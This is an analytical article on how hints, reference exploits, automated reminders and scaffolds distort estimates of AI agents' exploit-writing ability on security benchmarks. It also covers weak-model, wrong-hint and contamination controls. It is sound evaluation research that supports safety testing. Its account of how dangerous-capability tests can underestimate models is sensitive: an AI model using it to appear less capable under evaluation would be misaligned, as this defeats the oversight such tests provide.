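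The choice often supplies less than 3 bits. If four of the eight steps would work and the expert would accept any of them, the agent learns only which half to choose from, which is 1 bit.

The same calculation works for some written hints. AgentCyberRange has 17 types of flaw, so naming the type supplies at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1, bits. Some types are more common than others, so the average is about 3.7 bits for someone who knows their frequencies. An agent that has already worked out the type from the URL learns nothing from the hint. A free-form hint, such as a paragraph of advice, has no fixed list of alternatives to count, so testers need another way to estimate what the agent could have predicted.

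A bit count measures how far a hint narrows the agent's choices, not how much it raises the chance of success. One bit that steers an agent away from a dead end may raise that chance far more than several bits about an unimportant detail.

### Estimating unaided success from aided runs

If an agent almost never succeeds alone, testers may need thousands of runs to measure its success rate. Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed two methods that use aided runs instead. In expert best-of-N, a human guides the agent by choosing among its proposals, and testers then discount the result for that help. In the other method, they test the agent on separate parts of the task. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that both methods give less variable estimates than running the whole task unaided, but introduce bias.

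Expert best-of-N gave estimates that were too low on every task. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to an inherently flawed re-weighting factor, the number used to correct for the expert's help. A simple version of such a correction shows how the error can arise. In this example, an expert chooses among an agent's eight proposals at each of four steps. If testers assume that the agent would have made the expert's choice 1 time in 8, they divide its success rate by 8 for each choice, or by 4,096 in total. But if four of the eight proposals would have worked each time, the agent had a 1 in 2 chance of choosing well alone. The testers should then have divided by only 16, so their estimate is 256 times too low.

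The milestone method divides a task into ordered steps. Testers start the agent at each step from a prepared state, which is a very strong hint because it replaces all the earlier work. They then multiply the success rates to estimate the agent's success rate on the whole task. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent succeeds at each 10% of the time. The estimate for the whole task is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Testers would need about 10,000 full runs to expect one success, but 50 runs at each step would give about five successes per step.

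Højmark and colleagues found that this method also underestimated success on many real-world tasks, though less severely, because its assumptions are too restrictive. Multiplying the rates ignores any route that skips a step, and it gives too low an estimate if success at one step makes success at the next more likely. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a single hidden factor makes every attempt in a run succeed or every attempt fail. If the factor is favourable 10% of the time, testers measure a 10% success rate at each of two steps and estimate 1% for the whole task, but the true rate is 10%.

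Underestimating a model's capability is dangerous in a safety test. An agent that fails every time from prepared states may still be able to complete the task eventually, depending on whether it keeps its progress when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues consider an agent that fails all ten tries at each of four steps. They count each try at a single step as one attempt, and assume that the agent's chance at each step is never higher in real use than in the test. They then calculate how many attempts it can make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 169 attempts, or 185 with a more exact calculation by computer. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the limit is only 10.

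## Controls for what the hint or prior knowledge achieves alone

An agent that succeeds with a hint may have done very little if a weak agent could also pass the test with that hint, or if the hint would pass when submitted by itself. Even without a hint, an agent may have learned the same information from its training data or found it online. To detect these problems, testers can submit the reference material unchanged, give it to a much weaker model, replace it with wrong material, and check what the agent could have learned elsewhere.

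### Submitting the reference material unchanged

In the simplest control, the tester submits the PoC or exploit to the verifier exactly as the agent would receive it, without running an agent. If it passes, the task measures whether the agent can copy what it was given.

Suppose an agent solves 12 of 20 tasks when given reference exploits, and the unmodified exploits pass on 5 of the 20. The tester should drop those 5 tasks. Even if the agent solved all 5, it still has 7 successes on the remaining 15, and each required some change to the exploit.

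The control should get as many submissions as the agent because some exploits depend on timing and work only occasionally. An exploit that works 1 time in 10 has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten submissions. KEX-bench counts a run as a success if any submission passes, so a single failed replay wouldn't rule out that the agent succeeded by copying.

Jang and colleagues tested KEX-bench's Linux verifiers on 108 cases, running each three times on a freshly started virtual machine. In every run, the verifiers rejected 20 payloads that only triggered a flaw and two replays of exploits aimed at a target from an earlier boot, and they accepted four known-good exploits. The trigger-only payloads come closest to submitting a PoC unchanged, but the list of cases has no separate entry for the benchmark's own reference PoCs. Jang and colleagues don't claim to have tested the Windows verifier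 as thoroughly, though 20 of the 45 tasks run on Windows.

The old exploits failed because the verifier's random targets had changed. But an exploit that looks up the current target while running, or takes it as an input, can pass on any boot. The four known-good exploits probably work in one of these ways, since each passed on three fresh boots. If a tester gave an agent one of them as reference material, the agent might pass by submitting it unchanged, so the control is still needed when targets are random.

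A failed replay shows only that the agent had to change something, which may have been a single number. A tester can check this with a short script that inserts the current target into the reference material and changes nothing else. If the edited version passes, the agent had almost nothing to construct.

Neither version of the control accounts for techniques the model remembers. A model that learned from a public write-up how to exploit a particular flaw can apply the method to whatever target the verifier picks. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

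### Giving the hint to a much weaker model

Reference material that nearly solves a task may still fail when replayed unchanged. A weak model can make simple adaptations to it. If the weak model fails without the hint but succeeds with it, a strong model's success with the same hint is poor evidence of skill.

By this test, KEX-bench's PoCs don't reveal the solutions. Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, solved none of the 45 tasks when given the PoCs, and Gemma 4 31B solved one.

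In a more widely discussed case, Anthropic credited Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 with finding many serious flaws, including a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems. Stanislav Fort, the founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, soon reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that he had given the flawed code to small, cheap models. All eight models he tested found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. He concluded that much of the ability to find flaws is already widely available, and that the system around the model matters more than the model.

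Fort gave the models only the function that contained each flaw, so they didn't have to search for it. For FreeBSD, Fort told them which value came from the network. For OpenBSD, the prompt also pointed to the kind of arithmetic behind the flaw. With its hint, the FreeBSD task was too easy to separate the models. On OpenBSD, most of the small models failed despite a stronger hint, and only one of the eight models fully explained the flaw, while another partly explained it.

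Fort also asked seven models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. He credited every model with recognising that two common defences wouldn't get in the way, but the prompt had already told them this, so that part of the result measures reading comprehension. His grades for the proposed strategies are more informative, although nobody built or ran the exploits. When he added a limit on the attack's size, no model arrived at the method Mythos Preview had used, but several suggested untested alternatives.

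After Fort published these results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran seven models on both versions, up to three times each. They flagged the flawed function in all 20 runs but also flagged the repaired one in 13 of 19. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time. The perfect detection score is therefore partly due to the models' tendency to report flaws whether or not the code has any, which Fort says his prompt probably encouraged. A weak-model control on detection also needs a repaired version of the target.

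### Whether isolating the code was the decisive hint

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) objects that Fort's test gave models the answers. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning products, ran five models eight times each on the whole file containing each flaw, then on only the function containing it. Its prompt asked for vulnerabilities without describing them.

The table combines the results for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. It leaves out DeepSeek R1, because Semgrep's published figures for it contradict each other.

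| What the model received | FreeBSD: explained part of how the flaw works | OpenBSD: identified at least two of the flaw's three parts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 2 of 32 runs | 1 of 32 runs |
| Single function | 22 of 32 runs | At least 21 of 32 runs |

These counts include only answers with some explanation of the flaw, because a model that receives only one function gets no credit for naming it. Isolating the function raised success by more than 60 percentage points on both flaws, so Semgrep is right that it was a very strong hint.

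Semgrep says that none of the models found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints". But on FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 explained part of the mechanism in all 16 of their runs when given only the function. They missed Semgrep's top score because it also required them to name a particular size limit or the size of the overflow. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, says that the models mostly failed even when Semgrep pointed out the function. That is fair for OpenBSD under strict scoring, but not for FreeBSD.

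On OpenBSD, only 2 of the 32 runs with the isolated function identified all three parts of the flaw. The part the models usually missed appears to be the arithmetic that Fort's prompt pointed to, so his one extra sentence was probably a substantial hint by itself.

Fort argued in his original post that a good scaffold narrows the search anyway. *System Over Model* quotes Anthropic's description of its method, in which Claude first ranks the files by how likely they are to contain interesting bugs. Claude made that ranking without knowing where the flaws were, so it counts as part of the agent's performance, but Fort knew where they were when he picked out the functions, so his selection is a hint.

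To test small models without that hint, Fort built a scanner that checks each file in a codebase separately. He first ran six models on the 1,653-line file containing the FreeBSD flaw. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and correctly reported no such flaw in 17 of 18 runs on the repaired file. These results largely answer Semgrep's objection for that flaw, but the models still had some help, because the prompts contained examples tuned to common memory errors and Fort already knew that the flaw was one.

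Fort then scanned about 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of reported bugs passed the scanner's own checks. He reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants and found several real bugs, at least one of which a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed. Nobody had given the scanner the locations of those bugs. But much of the work of finding bugs is establishing which reports are real, and the small model didn't do that by itself.

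The scanner reliably detected only a handful of the 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The penetration tester notes in the essay that Fort doesn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw with the scanner.

Results for the same model can also conflict. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 reproduced both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws, while GPT-5.4 reproduced only the FreeBSD one. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. The prompts and scaffolds may account for the difference, so a weak model's failure in one setup is only limited evidence that the hint was insufficient.

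A weak model can also fail for trivial reasons. GPT-5.4-nano could spot bugs in the FreeBSD kernel but couldn't reliably format its answers as Fort asked, so he wrote a lot of code to interpret them. Without that code, the model might have failed the control repeatedly, which would have made the hint look less revealing than it was.

The dispute is about finding and explaining flaws. None of this shows that small models can build the exploits, and Fort doesn't say that it does. A weak-model control for exploit construction would have to give the small model the same hint, tools and budget as the strong one and run the code it writes, as KEX-bench does.

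### Supplying a matched but wrong hint

A hint can raise an agent's success rate for reasons other than the information in it. For example, a proof of concept (PoC) also gives the agent code to build on and suggests that the task is solvable. Testers can find out how much the content matters by supplying a hint that looks the same but is wrong.

*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) introduces AcquaBench, a test of this kind with three conditions. In CLEAN, the model gets only the information it is meant to have. In GOLD, it can also find a source containing a sentence that states the correct answer. SHAM uses the same source and sentence, but replaces the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type and about the same length.

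The tasks had nothing to do with security. Three fairly small models answered 135 questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each model answered every question through four interfaces, which gives 540 results per condition. The column for CLEAN minus SHAM is calculated here from the published counts:

| Model | CLEAN | GOLD | SHAM | GOLD minus CLEAN (points) | CLEAN minus SHAM (points) | GOLD minus SHAM (points) |
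|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% | 18.0 | 8.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% | 16.9 | 7.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% | 11.3 | 7.8 | 19.1 |

GOLD minus CLEAN is the ordinary hint effect. GOLD and SHAM differ only in the answer supplied, so GOLD minus SHAM tests whether success depends on the hint being correct. The difference of 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points shows that it does.

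GOLD minus SHAM combines the benefit of a right answer with the harm of a wrong one, as Luo and Peng point out, so it doesn't measure how much the correct hint helped by itself. In these results, SHAM scored 7 to 8 points below CLEAN, or roughly 30% to 40% of the gap between GOLD and SHAM. That drop also includes any effect of having an extra source to read, because CLEAN has no added source. A fourth condition, with an added source that contains nothing about the answer, would separate the two effects.

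The distinction matters most when the correct hint does little. In another experiment, Luo and Peng split the answer between two sources, neither sufficient alone, as when an agent might have to combine a patch with a description. For Qwen2.5 32B, GOLD beat SHAM by 14.6 points but beat CLEAN by only 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.9 to 13.2. A tester who reported only the 14.6-point difference would have claimed a large benefit from a hint that may not have helped.

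The correct hint also hid a difference between models. The larger Qwen model led the smaller one by 5.0 points in CLEAN but was 0.6 points behind in GOLD. The 0.6-point gap could be chance, so the order may not have reversed. But a tester who saw only the results with hints would have no reason to think the larger model was better.

The size of these effects may not carry over to exploit work. Luo and Peng tested models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on questions with short answers. A strong coding agent can run a suspicious PoC and find out within a few tool calls that it does nothing.

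For a patch, a matched wrong hint could be a real fix for a different flaw in the same component, with about the same number of changed lines. For a PoC, it could be an input for a different flaw of the same general type, in the same language and of about the same length. The target should have neither of these other flaws, because a verifier that checks only the effect might otherwise credit the agent for exploiting the wrong flaw. Testers should also submit the wrong PoC unchanged to confirm that it fails.

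A wrong PoC is rarely useless, because it may still show the agent how to reach the right component or compile a program for the target. SHAM could therefore score higher than CLEAN, which would mean that part of the PoC's benefit comes from general help that any similar file could provide. In that case, GOLD minus SHAM would understate what the correct PoC contributed.

The drop in score from a wrong hint is also informative. If one agent drops from 40% in CLEAN to 38% in SHAM and another drops from 40% to 20%, the first is probably better at checking the material it is given. That difference would matter to an attacker working from unreliable public PoCs, and a test with only correct hints can't measure it.

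### Genuine exploits that mislead

A working reference exploit for the right flaw can still be the wrong hint if it was written for a very different version of the kernel. It correctly shows the cause of the flaw, but the target's memory layout and active defences may differ, and the exploit's whole approach may no longer work.

An agent that trusts the exploit can spend most of its budget trying to repair an approach it should have abandoned. Without the exploit, it might have studied the target and found a better approach. Similarly, on CVE-Bench, AutoGPT did better over five attempts without the descriptions because it was free to find easier flaws.

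Testers shouldn't assume that a reference exploit sets an upper limit on what a model can do, because a model that fails with a working exploit might have succeeded without it. Testers can find out by running the same model with no exploit, with an exploit for another version of the target, and with an exploit for the version being tested. If the other version's exploit lowers success compared with no exploit, it misled the model. If it raises success, but by less than the exploit for the tested version does, it was a partial hint.

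The result also depends on what the agent is told about the exploit. If it is told that the exploit was written for a very different kernel, it has reason to check every step. Otherwise, it has to discover the mismatch itself. The tool-call budget can matter too, since an agent with a thousand calls may still benefit from an exploit that leads to no progress in the first hundred.

### Information that nobody listed

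Removing a hint from the prompt doesn't remove it from the model's training data. Most exploit benchmarks use public flaws, many of which have published patches, proof-of-concept exploits and detailed write-ups. Jang and colleagues therefore say that neither of KEX-bench's conditions is free of contamination (prior exposure to the tasks or their solutions).

One common check compares a model's results on flaws published before and after its training cutoff. Only three of KEX-bench's flaws are recent enough for this check, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. All three were published after the cutoffs of Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 4 31B, but only one was published after those of the Claude 4.6 models and the three GPT models. Kimi K2.5 has no documented cutoff.

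Counting each pair of scaffold and model separately, each condition has 16 attempts at post-cutoff tasks, but these provide very little evidence about memory. Ten of the 16 were made by pairs that solved nothing without a PoC, whether the flaw was old or new. Thirteen were at Windows tasks, where agents succeeded in only 3 of 220 attempts without a PoC. At that rate, 13 attempts would produce about 0.2 successes even if memory made no difference. Jang and colleagues sensibly decline to compare success rates before and after the cutoff.

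With more tasks, testers could compare two models with different training cutoffs. Suppose model A's training data ends in January and model B's in August. On flaws published before January, A solves 30% and B solves 50%, a lead of 20 points. On flaws published between the two cutoffs, which only B could have seen in training, A solves 20% and B solves 55%. B's lead is now 35 points, and memory may account for the extra 15. This estimate assumes that B's lead would otherwise have stayed the same, which may be false if the newer flaws are harder.

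Memorisation can distort the measured effect of a hint in either direction. A model that has memorised the PoC gains little from receiving it. But a two-line description that is nearly worthless by itself might prompt the model to recall a public write-up from its training data, making the hint look more useful than it would be on a new flaw. CyberGym's results are consistent with this inflation, since a description helped GPT-4.1 less on flaws published after its cutoff, though that comparison rests on very few tasks.

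Testers can use a flaw's public identifier to check whether a hint works by reminding the model of something it already knows. A CVE number reveals the year and almost nothing else about the flaw, so if adding only the number raises success, and the agent can't search the web, the model has probably remembered something. ExploitBench gives its agents both the identifier and a description, and its bugs come from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so its results are particularly vulnerable to recall. Testers could rerun it without the identifier and with the description reworded. If success fell, recall would be a likely cause, as long as the new description kept all the technical content.

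A model can still fail a task it saw in training. In another of his tests, Fort gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. The program comes from a well-known security benchmark, and he thinks it is almost certainly in the training data of large models, yet many of the larger ones got it wrong. Finding a task in the training data therefore doesn't show that a model solved it from memory.

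Web access raises the same problem during the run, as it did for the GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues tested. KEX-bench and ExploitGym largely block the web. Blocking prevents the problem but also removes ordinary documentation that any attacker would have. If success drops after blocking, either effect could be the cause.

Testers who leave web access on can check which pages the agent opened. Luo and Peng cite earlier research on agents that retrieved public benchmark questions and answers while being tested. They argue that such a record proves only that the agent saw the material. The agent might have succeeded anyway, and the tasks with answers online may be easier or harder than the others. A stronger check, adapted from their own method, would be to serve the agent a stored copy of the write-up, correct in some runs and with one essential detail changed in others. If success falls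 when the detail is wrong, the agent was relying on the page.

Unpublished flaws provide the clearest test. During his scan of the FreeBSD kernel, Fort found a memory bug that had apparently gone unreported for about 26 years. He then gave the file containing it to six models, which detected the bug in 17 of 19 runs. They can't have been repeating a public write-up, because there wasn't one. The rate probably overstates how well these models find new bugs, since Fort chose this one after GPT-5.4-nano had already found it. The test also covered only detection. To run the same control on exploit construction, testers would need new flaws whose details they can keep private until every model has been tested, and more flaws for later models.

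## Separating hints from scaffolds and coaching

Two agents can receive the same hints and still get different amounts of help, because scaffolds help too. A scaffold's system prompt may contain advice about exploit work, and its workflow may split the job into steps chosen by an expert. The scaffold may also include tools made for the task or send reminders during the run. If testers change the scaffold together with the hint or the model, they can't tell which change affected the score.

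Most of this help is the same for every task, whereas a hint is specific to one. But the two can be hard to tell apart. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a borderline case in PoCGen, a system that writes PoCs for flaws in JavaScript packages. PoCGen has prewritten messages for common failures. For example, if an attempt runs a command without the expected result, it adds a sentence to the next prompt suggesting what may have gone wrong. The wording never changes, but the model gets the message only after that kind of failure, so it works as a diagnosis by someone who knows how such attempts fail.

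A tool that looks up general techniques in a knowledge base is part of the scaffold, but if the knowledge base contains a write-up of the target, the tool also supplies a hint that the testers may not have listed.

### ExploitBench with and without reminders

Lee and Brumley ran ExploitBench under three conditions, which they call arms. In the main arm, all nine models used the same runner, a program that passes each model's tool calls to the target and returns the output. In the coaching arm, the same runner also sent automatic reminders. In the third arm, GPT-5.5 alone ran in Codex CLI, its developer's own tool. In each arm, each model tested had three runs (seeds) on each of the 41 bugs, with up to 300 turns per run, for a total of 2,337 runs.

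Lee and Brumley added the reminders because some models had stopped early in their first experiments. The runner sent one in three situations:

- When an agent went 50 turns without submitting anything to the grader, the runner asked it to submit what it had.
- At turn 225, the runner told the agent how many turns remained and asked it to concentrate on the most advanced capability still within reach.
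- When a model stopped calling tools before its turns ran out, the runner asked it to continue.

None of these messages contains information about the bug, so they are coaching but not hints. The table gives the number of bugs on which each model reached a capability in at least one of three runs, first without reminders and then with them:

| Model | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution | Average cost per run |
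|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 → 37 | 21 → 27 | 18 → 16 | $204 → $299 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 → 22 | 2 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $51 → $67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 → 8 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $28 → $20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 → 12 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | $30 → $46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 → 9 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $35 → $53 |
| GLM 5.1 | 3 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $6 → $7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $5 → $7 |
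| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $1 → $3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | $1 → $2 |

The nine models' combined count for engine primitives (tier 3) rose only from 89 to 94 with coaching, but coaching reversed the order of two leading public models. Gemini led GPT-5.5 by 16 bugs to 13 without reminders and trailed it by 8 to 22 with them. An average over all nine models would hide this reversal. Lee and Brumley conclude that developers can't swap one model for another and leave the coaching unchanged.

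Part of Gemini's fall has little to do with exploit skill. In the coaching arm, about three times as many of its runs ended early because of failures in its API, the service through which the runner reaches the model. Two other results fit this explanation. With reminders, Gemini reached the patched code on only 29 bugs, down from 40, although that step mostly requires reading the patch. It was also the only model whose average cost per run fell.

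The API failures may not fully explain why Gemini did worse with reminders. Among the bugs where it reached the patched code, Gemini built engine primitives on 40% without reminders and 28% with them. But a failure could also have ended a run after Gemini reached that code, or left Gemini with one full run on a bug instead of three. Repeating the interrupted runs would show how much of the drop remains without the failures.

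GPT-5.5's gain also has more than one possible explanation. ExploitBench credits a capability only after the agent submits a program that demonstrates it, so a reminder to submit could raise the score of a model that had already built a primitive but hadn't submitted it. A reminder to continue could instead give the model time to build something new. Testers could separate these effects by switching on one reminder at a time.

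Mythos Preview's drop from 18 full exploits to 16 could easily be due to chance. On the 18 bugs it exploited without reminders, it typically succeeded in two runs out of three, so a new set of runs could miss a few of them. But the reminders may also have changed its priorities, since with them it reached general primitives on six more bugs. In uncoached runs that reached a general primitive, the first one took an average of 206 turns. The reminder at turn 225 would often arrive soon afterwards, and an agent that follows it might secure that primitive instead of attempting the full exploit.

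Even the main arm includes some encouragement. In the opening prompt, Lee and Brumley tell every model that it "MUST NOT give up on the exploit", suggest using a debugger and ask for several tool calls at once. They also tell it to ignore anything it thinks it knows about the bug. The comparison therefore measures what reminders add to a prompt that already asks for persistence.

### What the vendor's tool added

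In Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 built engine primitives on 20 bugs, almost as many as with reminders, at an average cost of $10 per run instead of $51. It also achieved code execution on one bug, the only time a public model did so in any arm. GPT-5.5 had already earned every other flag on that bug in the main arm, so Codex CLI may have helped it finish, or it may have been luckier in the new runs.

Lee and Brumley call the tool's contribution small compared with the difference between models, because Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs without such a tool. That is fair for full exploits, but the scaffold matters more for engine primitives. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview in the main arm adds 22 bugs, while moving GPT-5.5 to Codex CLI adds seven and sending it reminders adds nine.

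Lee and Brumley also attribute differences within the main arm directly to the model. A shared runner removes differences between runners, but it can still suit one model better than another. With the shared runner, GPT-5.5's 13 bugs put it behind Gemini's 16, while its 20 with Codex CLI would have put it ahead. But Gemini didn't run in Google's own tool, so nobody knows which model would lead if each used its vendor's scaffold.

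They exclude coaching from the headline result because some models follow reminders and others ignore them, so a coached score would reflect both instruction-following and exploit skill. They also consider a coached score a poor reward for training, since a model could learn to depend on the reminders.

This is a good reason to leave coaching out when comparing what models do by themselves. It is a weaker reason when estimating risk, because an attacker can easily add three automatic messages. GPT-5.5's 22 bugs with reminders are therefore more relevant to risk than its 13 without them.

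### "Human hints" in the press

Software sent the reminders in the coached runs according to fixed rules, but some news coverage described them as human help. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reported that Mythos Preview had "occasional human hints", and Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* (2026) used the same phrase. Readers of either article could reasonably conclude that the agent was collaborating with an expert and was less autonomous than it was.

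Both articles also report that, with this help, Mythos Preview reached the highest tier on 21 of the 41 bugs and GPT-5.5 did so on two. The paper's counts for the coached runs are 16 and zero. The highest tier includes redirecting execution without running code the agent chose, but the paper gives the same two counts for that.

The difference is unexplained. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview's 122 runs cost $36,428, or $298.59 per run. This matches the paper's average for coached runs to the cent, so the runs are probably the same. The figures 21 and two also match the number of bugs on which each model reached general primitives, the second-highest tier, without reminders. Someone may have mixed up two columns, but the match could be a coincidence. The Decoder's cost for GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI is $25 per run, while the paper's is $10, so at least some of The Decoder's data came from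 elsewhere.

The Decoder also reports that the gap between the models widens in "fully autonomous mode", where Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 flags out of 16 and GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI averaged 4.30, compared with 9.90 and 5.51 with reminders. But in the paper, only GPT-5.5 used its vendor's tool. If the article's figures follow the same design, GPT-5.5 changed scaffold when the reminders stopped and Mythos Preview didn't, so the wider gap can't show how much either model depends on reminders.

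Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine that Mythos Preview can exploit a one-day flaw in Chrome "about 50% of the time". That fits 21 of 41 bugs, but the paper's figures are 44% (18 of 41) without reminders and 39% with them. Both figures count a bug as exploited if at least one of three runs succeeded. If Mythos Preview succeeded in an average of two runs out of three on those 18 bugs, a single run without reminders would succeed about 29% of the time.

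### The same PoC in two scaffolds

The reminders in ExploitBench contain no hint, so that experiment can't show whether a scaffold changes how much an agent gains from one. KEX-bench can, because Jang and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two scaffolds, Claude Code and OpenCode, both with and without PoCs. On the 25 Linux tasks, the two scaffolds had the same model provider, prompt, tools and limit on tool calls. The table shows the tasks solved without and with a PoC:

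| What the agent had to do | Tasks | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak a kernel address | 9 | 2 → 6 | 0 → 0 |
| Redirect execution | 6 | 2 → 5 | 4 → 6 |
| Read a chosen memory object | 6 | 1 → 4 | 0 → 2 |
| Overwrite a chosen memory object | 4 | 2 → 4 | 0 → 2 |
| All Linux tasks | 25 | 7 → 19 | 4 → 10 |

A PoC raised the number of solved tasks by 12 in Claude Code and by six in OpenCode. The interaction between scaffold and hint is therefore six tasks, or 24 percentage points. As with interactions between models and hints, its size depends on the scale. The relative increases were almost the same, with successes rising by a factor of 2.7 in Claude Code and 2.5 in OpenCode.

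Jang and colleagues compared the scaffolds with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks that one scaffold solved and the other didn't. On Linux with PoCs, Claude Code solved ten tasks that OpenCode didn't, and OpenCode solved one that Claude Code didn't. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.2% of the time (p = 0.012).

They ran the same test on all 70 closely matched pairs of results, which cover Linux with and without PoCs and Windows with PoCs. Claude Code succeeded where OpenCode failed in 17 pairs, and the reverse happened in six (p = 0.035). Most of that difference comes from Linux with PoCs. On Windows with PoCs, OpenCode solved six tasks and Claude Code solved five.

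These tests show that Claude Code did better with Sonnet, but they don't measure whether the PoCs helped more there. Treating the four Linux success rates as independent gives a rough 95% interval of −10 to +58 points for the interaction. Comparing the four results task by task would probably narrow the interval. With one run per task, the doubled hint effect is suggestive but could be due to chance.

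Two thirds of the interaction comes from the nine tasks that require leaking a kernel address. When given PoCs for these tasks, OpenCode tried to run a program 141 times, but it submitted an answer to the final checker on only four tasks and solved none. Claude Code tried 57 times, submitted an answer on seven tasks and solved six. OpenCode may therefore have had trouble turning its work into a checkable answer, which a PoC wouldn't help with.

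Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern on the ten Linux tasks that only Claude Code solved with PoCs. OpenCode made about twice as many tool calls (1,800 against 878), but it never reached the final checker on five tasks and hit the call limit on six. The comparison is partly circular, because they picked tasks that Claude Code had solved, and a successful agent can stop early. They present the pattern as a possible mechanism, not a demonstrated cause.

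### A pipeline that helps one model and holds back another

A specialised scaffold can even lower a strong model's score. Tran and colleagues compared PoCGen with direct prompting on 190 known flaws in JavaScript packages. The starting material was the code change that fixed each flaw, with its commit message but no vulnerability report, and the model had to produce a working PoC. They also tested both methods with PoCEvolve's prompt evolution, in which a model reviews failed attempts and rewrites the prompt:

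| Model | Direct prompting | PoCGen | Direct prompting with prompt evolution | PoCGen with prompt evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.5% | 48.4% | 28.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 77.9% | 64.2% | 85.3% | 79.5% |

Compared with direct prompting, PoCGen raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, the weaker model, by 28.9 points and lowered Qwen's by 13.7. Prompt evolution helped both models with either method, but Qwen still did better without PoCGen. Testing both models only with PoCGen would show a gap of about 16 points, compared with 58 under direct prompting. A scaffold that compensates for an older model's weaknesses can therefore hide much of a newer model's advantage.

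PoCGen may have hurt Qwen's performance partly because of how it handled the hint. With direct prompting, Qwen received the code change itself. Before PoCGen started, Qwen had to turn the change into a short report naming the type of flaw and the function to attack. An error in that report can misdirect all the later work. For one flaw, PoCGen targeted a library's standard function instead of the flawed one, and prompt evolution didn't correct the mistake.

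Across all types of flaw, Qwen solved 26 fewer with PoCGen than with direct prompting, and much of that loss may also come from command injection alone. With PoCGen, Qwen solved only 3 of the 28 command-injection flaws (about 11%), while adding prompt evolution raised this to 21 (75%). If direct prompting also solved 21 of them, command injection would account for 18 of the 26 lost flaws.

Tran and colleagues had also corrected PoCGen's original verifier for command injection, which accepted some exploits that didn't work. PoCGen's workflow may therefore have steered models towards answers that only the old verifier would accept. If so, much of Qwen's loss comes from a mismatch between PoCGen's workflow and the corrected verifier, and other specialised scaffolds may not hold strong models back.

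For GPT-4o-mini, some of the gain may come from extra effort. PoCGen can revise an exploit up to 30 times, and its generation step cost about 12 times as much per flaw as direct generation. With Qwen, that step cost about six times as much, yet PoCGen still did worse than direct generation, so extra effort alone doesn't ensure a higher score.

PoCGen with GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 64.6% of 559 flaws when it had full vulnerability reports, 16 points more than without them. But the test without reports used a smaller set of 190 flaws with a different mix of types, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the reports. Running PoCGen with reports on the same 190 flaws would measure that effect.

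### A plain agent as the baseline

When researchers build a specialised attack system around a new model, a high score could come from the model or the system. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) argues for also testing the same model in a plain coding agent, which can write and run programs but has no components built for security work. The gap between the two scores, which the paper calls the architecture residual, estimates how much the specialised scaffold contributes.

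The study used the 104 web challenges of the XBOW benchmark, in which an agent must retrieve a hidden flag. GPT-5 in Codex CLI with its default prompt solved 70 challenges (67.3%) in each of two runs. MAPTA, a system that divides the work among several agents, had a reported score of 76.9% with the same model, a residual of 9.6 points. PentestGPT V2, which adds memory, a knowledge base and a search over possible attack paths, had a reported score of 85.0% with GPT-5.2. Codex CLI with its default prompt averaged 79.8% with that model, so the residual was 5.2 points.

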